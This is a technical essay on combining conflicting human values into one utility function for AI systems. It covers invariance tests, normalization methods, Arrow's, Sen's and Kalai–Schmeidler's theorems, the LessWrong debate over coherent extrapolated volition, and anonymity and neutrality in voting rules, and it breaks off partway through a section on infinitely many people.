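# Invariance tests for procedures that combine human values into one utility function

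## What is being aggregated, and how does an invariance test work?

Value aggregation is the task of combining several sets of preferences, which usually conflict, into one. Elections do this for citizens. Philosophers face the same task when they ask how someone should act when unsure which moral theory is correct. AI developers face it when one system has to serve many people, or a single person whose wishes conflict. Several proposals in both philosophy and AI express the result as a utility function, which assigns each option a number that an agent can then try to maximize.

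A procedure that combines people's conflicting values into one utility function can't be scored for accuracy, because nobody knows the right compromise. Its consistency is easier to test. An invariance test changes something in the input that shouldn't matter, such as the name of an option or the unit on one person's scale, then reruns the procedure and compares the two answers. If the answers differ, the procedure's output depends on something arbitrary.

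### Utility functions and their units

The inputs come from value sources, each of which can be a person, a moral theory, or one of a person's many partial preferences. Every source evaluates the same options, which may be outcomes, policies, or the responses an AI system could give.

The least a source can supply is a ranking. If numbers represent a ranking, only their order carries information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the problem with averaging such numbers, using an example equivalent to two coin flips. The first flip yields an option numbered 2 or 4, and the second yields one numbered 0 or 5. The averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first flip looks better. Changing the 5 to a 10 keeps the options in the same order but raises the second average to 5, so the second flip now looks better.

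To get numbers whose averages mean something, one has to ask about gambles. The encyclopedia's example is a person who prefers a holiday in Cardiff to one in Bangkok, and Bangkok to Amsterdam. We offer this person a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the lottery is as attractive as a certain trip to Bangkok. If that chance is 3/4, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a scale exists for anyone whose preferences over gambles meet four conditions. The preferences must be complete and transitive, they must not jump suddenly as probabilities shift, and mixing the same third prospect into two gambles must not reverse their order. Such a person always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility.

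The endpoints 0 and 1 were arbitrary. If we set Amsterdam to 1 and Cardiff to 5 instead, Bangkok gets 4, and the new scale is u′ = 4u + 1. Adding a constant to a utility function, or multiplying it by a positive number, does not change any preference over gambles, just as converting Celsius to Fahrenheit changes the numbers but not the temperatures they describe.

This freedom is harmless for one person but becomes a problem with two. Two travellers can share the numbers 0, 0.75 and 1 even if one would be delighted with Cardiff and the other merely considers it the best of several bad options. Their choices between gambles don't reveal this difference, so we can't conclude from the numbers that Cardiff matters more to the first traveller.

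### Profiles, weights and procedures

A profile is the full list of inputs, with one ranking or utility function for each source. Weights say how much each source counts: equal shares for people, perhaps, or a decision-maker's degrees of belief in rival moral theories. An aggregation procedure is a rule that takes any admissible profile, together with the weights, and returns one ranking or one utility function. The most familiar procedure for utilities is the weighted sum

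W(x) = w₁u₁(x) + w₂u₂(x) + … + wₙuₙ(x),

where x is an option, uᵢ(x) the utility that source i gives it, and wᵢ the weight of that source. Many voting rules discard the sizes of the numbers and work from rankings alone.

### Four proposals that aggregate values

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should begin by carrying out what humankind would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. The sources are these extrapolated people, and the AI acts where their wishes cohere. Yudkowsky rejected a plain majority vote. He thought a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might cancel a minor, muddled one held by 60%, and that preventing something should take less agreement than steering the world into one specific future. He called his measures of muddle and unpredictability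 ad hoc and expected to replace them. Weighing the 10% against the 60% requires a way to compare the strength of different people's wishes, which utility functions over gambles do not supply.

Stuart Armstrong's 2019 research agenda starts with one person's partial preferences. A partial preference is a judgment in someone's mental model that compares two situations along one dimension, such as being rich rather than poor. The AI collects these judgments with their intensities, groups similar ones, and extends each group until it ranks all possible worlds on its own narrow criterion. It then normalizes the results (puts them on a common scale) and adds them. Meta-preferences, such as a wish to be more generous, raise or lower the weights of lower-level preferences. Armstrong wanted a utility function mainly because he expected it to stay stable when an agent modifies itself. He acknowledged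 that the process involves many free choices and hoped that they would not matter much. Invariance tests can check much of that hope. *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"* raises a different worry, that people are unreliable guides to how their own preferences should be combined, so the meta-preference step could make the result worse.

Maximizing expected choice-worthiness is a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. A theory's choice-worthiness function gives the strength of the reasons for each option. For each option, the rule multiplies each theory's number by the decision-maker's credence in that theory and adds the products, then picks the option with the highest total. As Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, the rule requires a fact about how a difference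 in value on one theory compares with a difference on another. A case from Armstrong's *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, with illustrative numbers, shows what can happen when the theories' numbers are used without rescaling. In an empty universe, someone can create either one person with welfare 10 or a thousand people with welfare 1 each. Average utilitarianism scores the two choices 10 and 1, and total utilitarianism scores them 10 and 1,000. For someone 99% confident in the average view, the expected scores are 10 and 10.99, so the rule picks the second choice because total utilitarianism's numbers are bigger, even though that view has only 1% of the credence.

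Of the four proposals, only reward models are already in everyday use. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people see two responses to the same prompt and mark the better one, and developers fit a function r that gives every response a score. They usually assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which a person prefers response y to response z with probability σ(r(y) − r(z)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) (*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences*, 2025). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of 1 means about 73%, and a lead of 2 about 88%. Developers fit r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible, then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The Bradley–Terry model describes one person whose choices are noisy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that when labelers differ among themselves, the same formula becomes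 an assumption about social choice, whether or not the developers intended one.

### The form of a test

Write P for a profile and F(P) for the answer that a procedure F returns. The tester chooses a transformation T of the input and states in advance what the answer should do in response; call that predicted change S. The procedure passes on this profile if

F(T(P)) = S(F(P)).

Often S is no change at all. For example, anonymity requires the result to stay the same when two equally weighted sources swap their values. In other tests, the result must change in a way that corresponds to the change in the input. Under neutrality, if A wins and the tester then swaps the names of options A and B everywhere, B must win.

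An invariance test compares at least two runs of a procedure, so a single answer can't reveal a failure, however odd it looks. Procedures can be shown to fail some other requirements with only one run. For example, the Pareto condition says that if every source prefers one option to another, the result must too, and a single profile with its answer can expose a violation. Caiata, Armstrong and Larson (2025), in *What Voting Rules Actually Do*, limited their study of voting rules to requirements of this kind.

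An invariance test can be run on a small profile of two sources, u and v, each with weight 1. Source u cares only about getting option A. Source v likes B best and A least, and considers C exactly as good as a gamble with a 20% chance of B and an 80% chance of A.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source u | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Source v | 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum u + v | 1 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Sum u + 10v | 1 | 10 | 2 |

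The plain sum ranks A and B joint first, with C well behind. Multiplying v by 10 gives 0, 10 and 2, which describe the same preferences over the options and over all gambles between them. Unit invariance requires that such a change to one source leave the ranking unchanged. The plain sum fails this test because B now ranks first, C second and A last.

Any multiplier above 1 breaks the tie in favour of B, and any multiplier below 1 breaks it in favour of A, so the choice of unit for v determines the winner. Above 5, C also overtakes A. Multiplying v by 10 has the same effect as giving v ten times the weight, so "equal weights" has no meaning until someone fixes the units. Adding a constant to v doesn't change the ranking, as Armstrong notes in *Intertheoretic utility comparison simple theory*. For example, adding 5 to every number of v raises every total by 5.

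Someone could still defend a procedure that fails the test by arguing that the tenfold numbers carry information, because v really does care ten times as much. If so, the transformation changed something that matters, and the sum should reflect it. Every invariance test rests on a judgment about what is arbitrary. Here, treating the scale as arbitrary is easy to defend as long as the sources supply only preferences over gambles, since the transformation did not change those preferences.

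### Three ways to fix the unit

A normalization is a rule for choosing each source's unit before adding the sources together. Three normalizations matter most here. In the formulas, the mean counts every option equally, and sd(u) is the standard deviation, the square root of the average squared distance from the mean.

| Normalization | New value of option x | Divisor for u | Divisor for v |
|---|---|---|---|
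| Range | (u(x) − min u) / (max u − min u) | 1 | 1 |
| Max-mean | (u(x) − mean u) / (max u − mean u) | 0.667 | 0.6 |
| Variance | (u(x) − mean u) / sd(u) | 0.471 | 0.432 |

Range normalization sets each source's worst option to 0 and its best to 1. Max-mean normalization sets the distance from a source's average option to its best option to 1. Armstrong interprets this distance as the improvement an agent is there to make, from what a random policy would achieve to what the best policy would. Variance normalization gives all sources the same variance. Normalizing a source that is indifferent between all options would require dividing by zero, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave such a source unchanged, since it cannot affect the ranking.

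All three normalizations pass the test that the plain sum failed, because multiplying v by 10 also multiplies its divisor by 10 and leaves the normalized numbers unchanged. But they can give different results. Under range normalization, A and B remain tied. Max-mean normalization gives 1.5 to A and 1.67 to B, and variance normalization gives 2.12 to A and 2.31 to B (leaving out the subtracted constants, which are the same for every option), so B wins narrowly under both. Passing the unit test therefore does not settle which common scale to use.

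### What a pass or a failure establishes

A single counterexample proves that a procedure lacks an invariance. The table with u and v shows that the plain sum is not unit-invariant, however many other cases it passes. Passing a test proves much less, because there are too many cases to check. With 55 voters, there are about 10⁷³ ways to reorder the voters in a single profile.

Only a proof can establish invariance in every case. For range normalization, the proof takes one line. Replacing u with au + b, where a is positive, turns the formula into a(u(x) − min u) / a(max u − min u). The b terms have subtracted out, and a cancels, which leaves the original formula.

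A procedure that declares all options tied, whatever the input, passes every test mentioned so far but is useless. Theorists therefore pair invariance tests with other demands, such as the Pareto condition. Sometimes no procedure can meet all the demands at once, as in Arrow's theorem about rankings.

When researchers can't prove that a procedure passes an invariance test, they can measure how often it fails, an approach that suits neural networks trained to act as voting rules. Hornischer and Terzopoulou (2024), in *Learning How to Vote with Principles*, trained networks to imitate standard rules and then tested them on 400 sampled profiles, with 50 random renamings of the options for each. One network trained on plurality voting, where the option with the most first places wins, missed the correct winners in only 4.6% of cases but violated neutrality on 19.5% of profiles, although plurality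 itself never does. The comparison is somewhat harsh, because one mismatch in 50 renamings counts as a failure, while accuracy requires only one right answer. Still, a network can copy a rule's answers closely without learning its symmetry. Adding renamed examples to the training data did not reliably help. In a later experiment, averaging a network's output over all renamings, which builds in the symmetry, raised its neutrality from 72.5% to 100%.

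A failure rate depends on the sampled profiles as much as on the procedure. Caiata and colleagues found that the violation rates of many voting rules shift considerably with the population of voters. A low average failure rate is also not very reassuring when an interested party can choose how to describe the input, because that party will look for the rare profile where the description changes the result.

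Computers can also search for contradictions between requirements using a SAT solver, a program that decides whether any assignment of true and false values satisfies a logical formula. Researchers write a formula that is satisfiable exactly when some procedure meets all the requirements for a given number of sources and options. If the solver finds that the formula is unsatisfiable, no such procedure exists at that size. In *Automated Search for Impossibility Theorems in Social Choice Theory* (2014), Geist and Endriss ran this check on every subset of a list of requirements for ranking sets of objects, and used a general lemma to extend each small impossibility to all larger cases.

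The main obstacle is the number of profiles. Four options can be ranked in 24 ways, so twelve voters can produce about 3.7 × 10¹⁶ profiles. *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving* (2016) shows, for four options and twelve voters, that under any rule that elects the option which beats every other by majority whenever one exists, some voter can do better by staying home. The researchers first solved an easier version of the problem, noticed that its proof used only 10 of the 24 rankings, and then searched again among profiles built from those 10.

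## Does Arrow's theorem rule out combining human values?

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no procedure for combining rankings can meet five conditions, each of which seems modest. Some writers have treated this as a serious objection to building an AI around humanity's combined values. Whether the theorem applies to procedures that work with utility functions depends mostly on the assumption that nobody can compare how strong different sources' preferences are.

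### The five conditions

Arrow's procedures take one ranking from each source, possibly with ties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) gives the conditions in what is now their standard form:

- Unrestricted domain: the procedure returns an answer for every possible profile of rankings.
- Social ordering: the answer is always a complete and transitive ranking, possibly with ties.
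- Weak Pareto: if every source strictly prefers x to y, the answer ranks x strictly above y.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA): if every source compares x and y the same way in two profiles, the two answers also compare x and y the same way.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no source whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the other sources prefer.

With three or more options and a finite number of sources, no procedure meets all five of Arrow's conditions. Only one of them, independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), is an invariance test. The tester changes how the sources rank the other options, keeps each source's comparison of x and y the same, and checks that the combined ranking still orders x and y as before.

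Majority voting on each pair of options shows how the conditions collide. Take three sources with these rankings:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source 1 | A | B | C |
| Source 2 | B | C | A |
| Source 3 | C | A | B |

Sources 1 and 3 rank A above B, so A beats B. Sources 1 and 2 rank B above C, so B beats C. But sources 2 and 3 rank C above A, so C beats A, and the majority preferences form a cycle. Majority voting satisfies Pareto and IIA and has no dictator, but it doesn't return a ranking for these preferences.

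The Borda count always returns a ranking but fails IIA. In the encyclopedia's example, three voters rank four candidates, and each ranking gives four points for first place down to one for last. One voter ranks them ABCD and two rank them BACD, so B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B from second place to last, B drops to 9 points and A wins, even though all three voters still rank A and B in the same order as before.

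### Why no procedure can meet all five

One standard proof of Arrow's theorem uses decisive groups. A group of sources is decisive if, for every pair of options, the answer ranks one above the other whenever all the group's members do, whatever everyone else prefers. By the Pareto condition, the group of all sources is decisive. The proof shows that every decisive group with two or more members contains a smaller decisive group.

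The first step is to show that a group that prevails over everyone else on one pair of options prevails on every pair. Suppose all members of group G prefer x to y, everyone else prefers y to x, and the answer ranks x above y. By IIA, the answer ranks x above y whenever the sources split this way. Now suppose there is a third option z. The members of G rank x first, y second and z third, while everyone else ranks y above both x and z, and compares x with z in any way. The answer still ranks x above y, and it ranks y above z by Pareto, so by transitivity it ranks x above z. By IIA, this last ranking depends only on how the sources compare x with z, and we fixed that comparison only for the members of G. So the answer ranks x above z whenever all members of G prefer x to z.

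Suppose next that G's members rank z above x and x above y, while everyone else ranks both z and y above x. This profile similarly shows that G has the power to place z above y. Repeating the two steps extends G's power to every pair of options, so G is decisive.

For the second step, take any decisive group with at least two members and split it into two smaller groups, G₁ and G₂. Give the sources these rankings, which are the same three that produced the majority cycle:

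| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| G₁ | x | y | z |
| G₂ | y | z | x |
| Everyone else | z | x | y |

Both halves of the decisive group prefer y to z, so the answer ranks y above z. If the answer also ranks x above z, it matches the preference of G₁ alone, because no other source prefers x to z. Otherwise, z is at least level with x, so the answer ranks y above x, which only G₂ prefers. In either case, the first step shows that the group whose preference was matched is decisive.

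Because the number of sources is finite, we can repeat the split until one source is left, and that source is a dictator. With infinitely many sources, a dictator need not exist, but arbitrarily small fractions of the sources can still be decisive, as Greaves and Lederman (2016) point out in *Aggregating extended preferences*.

### Does it matter that humanity has only one profile?

Arrow's proof uses several imaginary profiles, but people have only one actual set of values. Ian Little objected in 1952 that if tastes changed, we would expect a new social ranking but wouldn't require it to bear any particular relation to the old one. Rejecting all such requirements means rejecting IIA, which Arrow's proof needs.

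Arrow considered many profiles because we choose the procedure before we know what people want. Measurement error is another reason to consider them. If we can only estimate people's values, we will want to know how the answer changes when the estimates do, which means running the procedure on profiles other than the actual one. Both reasons apply to an AI that has to learn what people value. Little's objection also doesn't apply to every version of the theorem. In 1976 Parks, and independently Kemp and Ng, proved versions that use only a single profile. They replaced IIA with a neutrality condition, which requires the answer to treat two pairs alike if the sources compare x with y exactly as they compare z with w.

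A milder response is to accept many profiles but not all. Suppose the options lie along a line, and each source has a favourite point and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed that majority voting then never cycles, provided the number of sources is odd. This assumption is plausible for the temperature of porridge (the encyclopedia's example) and perhaps for a tax rate, but much less so for whole futures, which differ in many ways at once.

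### Do strengths of preference provide an escape?

Arrow deliberately left out strengths of preference. He held that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* traces to the neoclassical economics of his time. An obvious response is to restore the strengths by asking each source for a utility function instead of a ranking.

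Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that using utility functions as inputs isn't enough to avoid the impossibility. He restated Arrow's conditions for utility functions, so that IIA allows the ranking of x and y to depend on the utilities that the sources give x and y. When he also required unit invariance, the impossibility still held.

Suppose one source gives A a utility of 0.9 and B a utility of 0.1, while another gives them 0.51 and 0.49. Under IIA, the procedure can use only these numbers when it compares A with B. Unit invariance allows us to subtract 0.1 from the first source's numbers and divide by 0.8, and to subtract 0.49 from the second source's numbers and divide by 0.02. Both sources then give A a utility of 1 and B a utility of 0, so the apparently strong preference and the apparently weak one are identical. The procedure can use only how each source ranks A and B, so Arrow's proof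 applies.

The calculation also suggests two ways to avoid the impossibility. One is to compare units across sources, so that 0.8 and 0.02 can be meaningfully compared. The other is to let the procedure measure utilities relative to other options, as when the traveller's utility for Bangkok depended on Amsterdam and Cardiff. This second approach means giving up IIA in this pairwise form.

Some proposals look for a simple way to make people's values comparable. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki ask voters to grade options with words such as "good" or "poor", and then compare options by their median grades. This method satisfies all of Arrow's conditions, restated for grades, but it works only if voters use the words in the same way. Michael Morreau showed in 2016 that if voters' thresholds for awarding a grade may differ widely, grades carry no more information than rankings, and a theorem closely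 related to Arrow's applies.

Another approach uses extended preferences, such as Agnes's preference for being herself eating meat over being Brandon eating meat. One person's extended preferences already compare the positions of different people. But Brandon's may differ from Agnes's, so the procedure has to combine those too. Greaves and Lederman prove a variant of Arrow's theorem for this case and recommend that defenders of the approach give up IIA.

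### Kalai and Schmeidler's theorem

Sen's version of IIA applies to two options at a time, which is too few to show how strong a preference is. The economist Paul Samuelson conjectured that Arrow's result would hold even for von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. Kalai and Schmeidler proved this, given one extra condition, in *Aggregation Procedure for Cardinal Preferences* (1977).

In their setting, each source supplies a cardinal preference, which is a utility function together with all its rescaled and shifted versions. The procedure must return a cardinal preference too, and it must respect unanimous preferences, have no dictator, and satisfy cardinal IIA. Cardinal IIA requires that if each source's cardinal preference over a subset of the options is the same in two profiles, the resulting cardinal preference over that subset is also the same in both. Over a subset of three options, the procedure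 can therefore take into account strength of preference, meaning how much better A is than C relative to how much better C is than B.

Range normalization is one procedure the condition excludes. In this example, source u's utilities stay the same, and source v's change only for D.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source u | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Source v, first profile | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
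| Sum, first profile | 1 | 1 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Source v, second profile | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −1 |
| The same after range normalization | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Normalized sum, second profile | 1.5 | 1 | 1.45 | 0 |

In the first profile, C wins. In the second, v rates D so low that normalization squeezes the other three options together at the top of v's scale. This halves the weight of v's preferences among A, B and C, and A wins. D is neither source's top choice, and v's cardinal preferences over A, B and C haven't changed, so range normalization fails cardinal IIA. Adding v's second-profile numbers without normalizing them gives 1, 1, 1.2 and −1, so C still wins. The unnormalized sum passes this test but fails unit invariance.

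The extra condition is continuity, meaning small changes in the profile produce only small changes in the result. Kalai and Schmeidler showed that the impossibility holds with this condition and fails without it. Aanund Hylland published a comment on their theorem in 1980. *Aggregation of Models, Choices, Beliefs, and Preferences* (2021) cites the comment and their paper together for the claim that Arrow's negative conclusion still holds for von Neumann–Morgenstern preferences. The same work reaches a positive result by first fixing how the utilities are normalized. If the procedure then satisfies a strengthened Pareto condition for groups, it must be a weighted sum in which everyone has positive weight.

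Continuity depends on which preferences count as close to each other. In *Von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities and Cardinal Preferences*, Chichilnisky (1983) describes a standard choice, which she credits to Kalai and Schmeidler among others. It applies range normalization to every source and then compares the numbers. A source that is indifferent between all options gets only zeros, while a source with utilities 0.001, 0 and 0 gets 1, 0 and 0. The second result is the same for any positive first number, however small, so indifference is an isolated point.

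The isolation causes trouble when sources cancel out. Suppose u gives A, B and C the utilities 1, 0 and 0.5, and v gives them 0, 1 and 0.5. The sum is 1 for every option, so the result is total indifference. If v's utility for C rises to 0.51, the sums are 1, 1 and 1.01, and stretching them to the range from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0 and 1. If it falls to 0.49, the sums are 1, 1 and 0.99, and stretching them gives 1, 1 and 0. A change of 0.02 in one utility therefore moves C from clearly best to clearly worst. The stretching causes this jump, since the sums differ by only 0.01 in each case.

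Chichilnisky proved that the problem goes beyond sums. With a finite number of options, at least three, no continuous procedure can both treat the sources alike and adopt any preference they all share. Her proof doesn't use IIA. With three options, the preferences other than indifference form a closed loop, like the directions on a compass. North and south have no natural average, and a slight turn by one can move the average from east to west. Since every procedure that treats sources equally and respects unanimity breaks this form of continuity, breaking it is only a weak reason to reject any one of them.

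### What changes when strengths are comparable?

In *A Group Preference Axiomatization with Cardinal Utility*, Keeney (1975) replaced the rankings in Arrow's conditions with utilities and got a possibility result. His conditions resemble those of Kalai and Schmeidler. For instance, removing an option must leave the group's utilities for the remaining options unchanged, except for their unit and zero point. Unlike Kalai and Schmeidler, Keeney treats each person's utilities as given and doesn't rescale them when the list of options changes.

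For options with known consequences, many formulas satisfy his conditions. The group's utility must never fall when one person's utility rises, and it must rise with the utility of at least two people. For options with uncertain consequences, he applied an earlier theorem by John Harsanyi and found that only weighted sums satisfy the conditions, with no negative weights and at least two positive ones.

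Someone still has to choose the weights. Keeney describes a benevolent dictator who asks how large a gain for one person would match a given gain for another. Suppose she judges that raising the first person from 0 to 0.4 is as good as raising the second from 0 to 1. Then the weights satisfy 0.4k₁ = k₂, and if they add up to 1, they are about 0.71 and 0.29. Keeney admits that such comparisons are hard but thinks groups often make them implicitly. His result doesn't contradict Sen's or Kalai and Schmeidler's, because it relies on information that their settings exclude.

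### The dispute over coherent extrapolated volition

These theorems entered the discussion of Yudkowsky's proposal through posts on the forum LessWrong. In *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2011) asked what an AI should do if people's extrapolated preferences don't converge. He wanted its utility function to satisfy Pareto and IIA, to have no dictator, and to give the same decision every time. He thought Arrow's theorem blocked this only if preferences are just rankings. He argued that neuroscience had removed this obstacle because the brain encodes preferences on a scale with a natural unit, action potentials per second.

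Wei Dai replied that economists already work with utility functions, and that the difficulty is in combining them when infinitely many functions fit each person's preferences. He thought it "morally indefensible" to use whichever function an agent happens to have in its head. Sen's theorem supports his point about the difficulty of combining them. But Muehlhauser's proposal offers more than a separate scale for each person, because firing rates have the same unit in every brain. If firing rates measured how much each preference should count, the theorem would not apply to the proposal.

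That "if" is the weak part. Another commenter, roystgnr, imagined making all his utilities a hundred times larger, which would leave his own choices the same but give him far more influence over any collective decision. Scott Alexander worried that the neural signal measures wanting, whereas the AI should look for something closer to approval. Muehlhauser had no answer to the problem of combining the scales, which he said went beyond his post. A shared physical unit avoids the mathematical obstacle, but it doesn't show that a person with faster-firing neurons should have more influence.

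An anonymous post, *A Difficulty in the Concept of CEV* (2013), used Kalai and Schmeidler to argue that cardinal preferences don't help. It concluded that Yudkowsky's AI would have to model human preferences without a continuity axiom, which would exclude von Neumann–Morgenstern utilities. This confuses the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom, under which one person's preferences don't jump as probabilities shift, with Kalai and Schmeidler's continuity condition, which applies to the procedure that combines many people's preferences. Everyone's preferences can satisfy the first while the procedure violates the second, as happened when u and v cancelled out. So the theorem gives no reason to drop the continuity axiom when modeling individuals.

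Yudkowsky asked what would go wrong if we added everyone's utility functions and ignored scaling. Qiaochu_Yuan replied that the theorem doesn't cover this, because Kalai and Schmeidler treat all rescaled versions of a utility function as the same preference, whereas the sum needs one particular version for each person. The post's author accepted the correction. The reply is right, but it leaves open where those versions come from. Gwern noted that ignoring scale gives people an incentive to become utility monsters, whose enormous numbers outweigh everyone else's, much as a lax election encourages ballot stuffing.

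Qiaochu_Yuan also pointed out that normalizing before adding violates cardinal IIA, because leaving out some options changes the normalization, as in the example with D. This reply succeeds, and it is the most useful in the thread because it turns a general impossibility into the specific question of whether a losing option may still affect the result. Yudkowsky thought it sometimes should. He imagined an auction in which everyone has the same amount of money and can pay to prevent options as well as to bring them about. Removing an option that wasn't going to win could then change what somebody has to pay.

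The criticism of continuity is only partly right. Qiaochu_Yuan and another commenter, Nisan, objected that Kalai and Schmeidler's notion of closeness isolates indifference from every other preference. The cancellation example supports this objection. Qiaochu_Yuan would have counted two preferences as close whenever some of the utility functions representing them are close. That removes the jump at cancellation but creates another. Any utility function can be scaled down towards zero, so indifference becomes close to every preference. If the result follows v when u is indifferent, continuity then forces it to follow v whatever preference u represents. Normalized sums pass under this definition only if we exclude indifferent sources. Redefining closeness also doesn't avoid Sen's theorem, which has no continuity condition.

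In a reply, the post's author said that an imperfect procedure would "shatter" human values. Nothing in the theorems supports this, and the commenter jacobt was right that breaking one of Arrow's conditions need not cause a catastrophe. The theorems show that a procedure must fail on some profile, but not how often such profiles occur or how much anyone loses. In the example with D, v ends up with A instead of C, a loss of a quarter of the distance between its best and worst options.

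## Should renaming the options or the people change the result?

Arrow's condition against dictators rules out only the most extreme favouritism. A rule that gives one person two votes and everyone else one can still meet it. Anonymity is stricter, because it requires the answer to stay the same when equally weighted sources swap values. Neutrality is the matching condition for options. It requires that renaming the options changes the answer only by applying the same renaming to it.

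The case for anonymity is that any good reason to give a source more say should be reflected in the weights, where everyone can see it. The case for neutrality is that an option's name doesn't show how much anyone values it, and a rule that depends on names lets its designer favour an outcome in advance. Some rules break neutrality on purpose. A two-thirds requirement for constitutional amendments favours the existing text, and Yudkowsky's lower bar for preventing something favours prevention.

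### Majority rule and May's theorem

Kenneth May proved in 1952 that majority rule is the only rule for choosing between two options that is unaffected by renaming the options or the people and also satisfies positive responsiveness. Positive responsiveness means that if an option wins or ties and a voter then changes their vote in its favour, it must win outright.

*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches the proof, which is easy to follow with five voters. Suppose three people prefer A, two prefer B, and the rule lets B win or tie. If the options swap names, neutrality implies that A wins or ties with two supporters against three, and anonymity implies that this holds whichever two people support A. Now suppose that, in the original profile, one of A's supporters switches to B. B had already won or tied and has gained a vote, so positive responsiveness makes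 B the sole winner. But A now has two supporters against three, so A should win or tie. This contradiction means that A must win the original vote alone. When the two sides are equal in number, swapping the names has the same effect as swapping the supporters, so the rule must declare a tie.

May's theorem takes rankings as inputs, but it also covers some procedures that use utilities. With two options, each of the three normalizations (range, max-mean and variance) gives every source that isn't indifferent the same difference in utility between its preferred option and the other one. Adding the normalized utilities with equal weights is then equivalent to counting votes. The theorem doesn't cover the sum of unnormalized utilities, because that sum depends on the sizes of the differences between utilities.

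With three or more options, many more rules satisfy the three conditions. Horan, Osborne and Sanver (2018) point out in *Positively Responsive Collective Choice Rules and Majority Rule* that any scoring rule that gives strictly more points for each higher place satisfies their version of the conditions. The Borda count is one such rule.

Anonymity requires more than giving every voter an equal role. In *Equitable Voting Rules* (2018), Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues describe nine voters split into three counties, with voters 1 to 3 in the first, 4 to 6 in the second and 7 to 9 in the third. Each county elects a representative by majority, and the representatives then vote. If voters 1 to 5 support A and voters 6 to 9 support B, A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 trade votes, B carries two counties and wins, so the system isn't anonymous. Every voter still has an equal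 role, because for any two voters, some rearrangement of the whole electorate puts one in the other's place and never changes the result, however people vote.

This weaker kind of equality permits rules that May's theorem excludes. Some let a bloc of about 2√n of the n voters decide the election, but none lets a bloc smaller than √n do so. In an electorate of 140 million, √n is nearly 12,000. If every pair of voters must also have the same role as every other pair, majority rule is again the only neutral and responsive rule for most large electorates.

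### When a tie is unavoidable

Anonymity and neutrality conflict when a rule must always name one winner. Xia (2022) gives a short proof in *Most Equitable Voting Rules*. In the proof, one source prefers A to B, the other prefers B to A, and the rule picks A. If we swap the names of the options, neutrality requires the rule to pick B. But the sources have only swapped rankings, so anonymity requires the rule to pick A again. The same contradiction follows if the rule picks B for the original profile.

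Breaking the tie with a fixed order of options would violate neutrality, and using a casting vote would violate anonymity. A coin toss treats both sources and both options alike, but its result is a lottery over the options. A procedure that returns a utility function doesn't have to break the tie, since it can give A and B the same utility. An AI that maximizes the function still has to choose between them, but neither choice is worse according to that function.

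Ozkes and Sanver (2020), in *Anonymous, neutral, and resolute social choice revisited*, restate a 1980 result by Hervé Moulin about n sources that each rank m options without ties. An anonymous and neutral rule can always pick a single Pareto-efficient winner (one that the sources don't all rank below the same other option) if and only if n has no prime divisor less than or equal to m. With 35 sources, such a rule exists for up to four options but not for five.

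Whenever the condition holds, one rule that works is to keep only the options with the most first places, look at how the sources rank those, and repeat until no more options drop out. If k options remain, they have equal numbers of first places, so k divides n. Since k is at most m, the condition means k must be 1.

When the condition fails, a cycle can force a tie. In the earlier example of cyclic majorities, three sources ranked three options ABC, BCA and CAB. Renaming A as B, B as C and C as A produces the same three rankings, but each now belongs to a different source. Every option changes its name, so an anonymous and neutral rule can't choose any of them as the sole winner. If all three sources also rank a fourth option, D, last, such a rule can name a single winner, but it has to be D, because the renaming doesn't change D. Moulin showed in 1991 that, without the demand for efficiency,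 an anonymous and neutral single-winner rule exists exactly when m isn't a sum of divisors of n greater than 1. Four isn't a sum of threes, so such a rule exists for three sources and four options.

An AI that compares policies or responses will usually have far too many options to meet the 1980 condition. But ties are forced only on perfectly balanced profiles, which detailed utilities will seldom produce. Xia also shows that every anonymous and neutral rule has a tie-breaker that preserves both properties on every profile where any tie-breaker could.

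### Infinitely many people

Henry Sidgwick argued that the time at which people live can't affect the value of their happiness. Zame (2007), in *Can intergenerational equity be operationalized?*, cites him for the ideal of equal regard for everyone, including people not yet born. If the future has no end, this ideal can conflict with strong Pareto, the condition that a world is better if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. Suppose there is one person for every integer, and compare two worlds:

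| Person | … | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare in world X | … | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | … |
| Welfare in world Y | … | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | … |

Moving everyone's welfare one place to the left turns X into Y, so anonymity implies that the worlds are equally good. But Y is better for person 0 and worse for nobody, so strong Pareto implies that Y is better.

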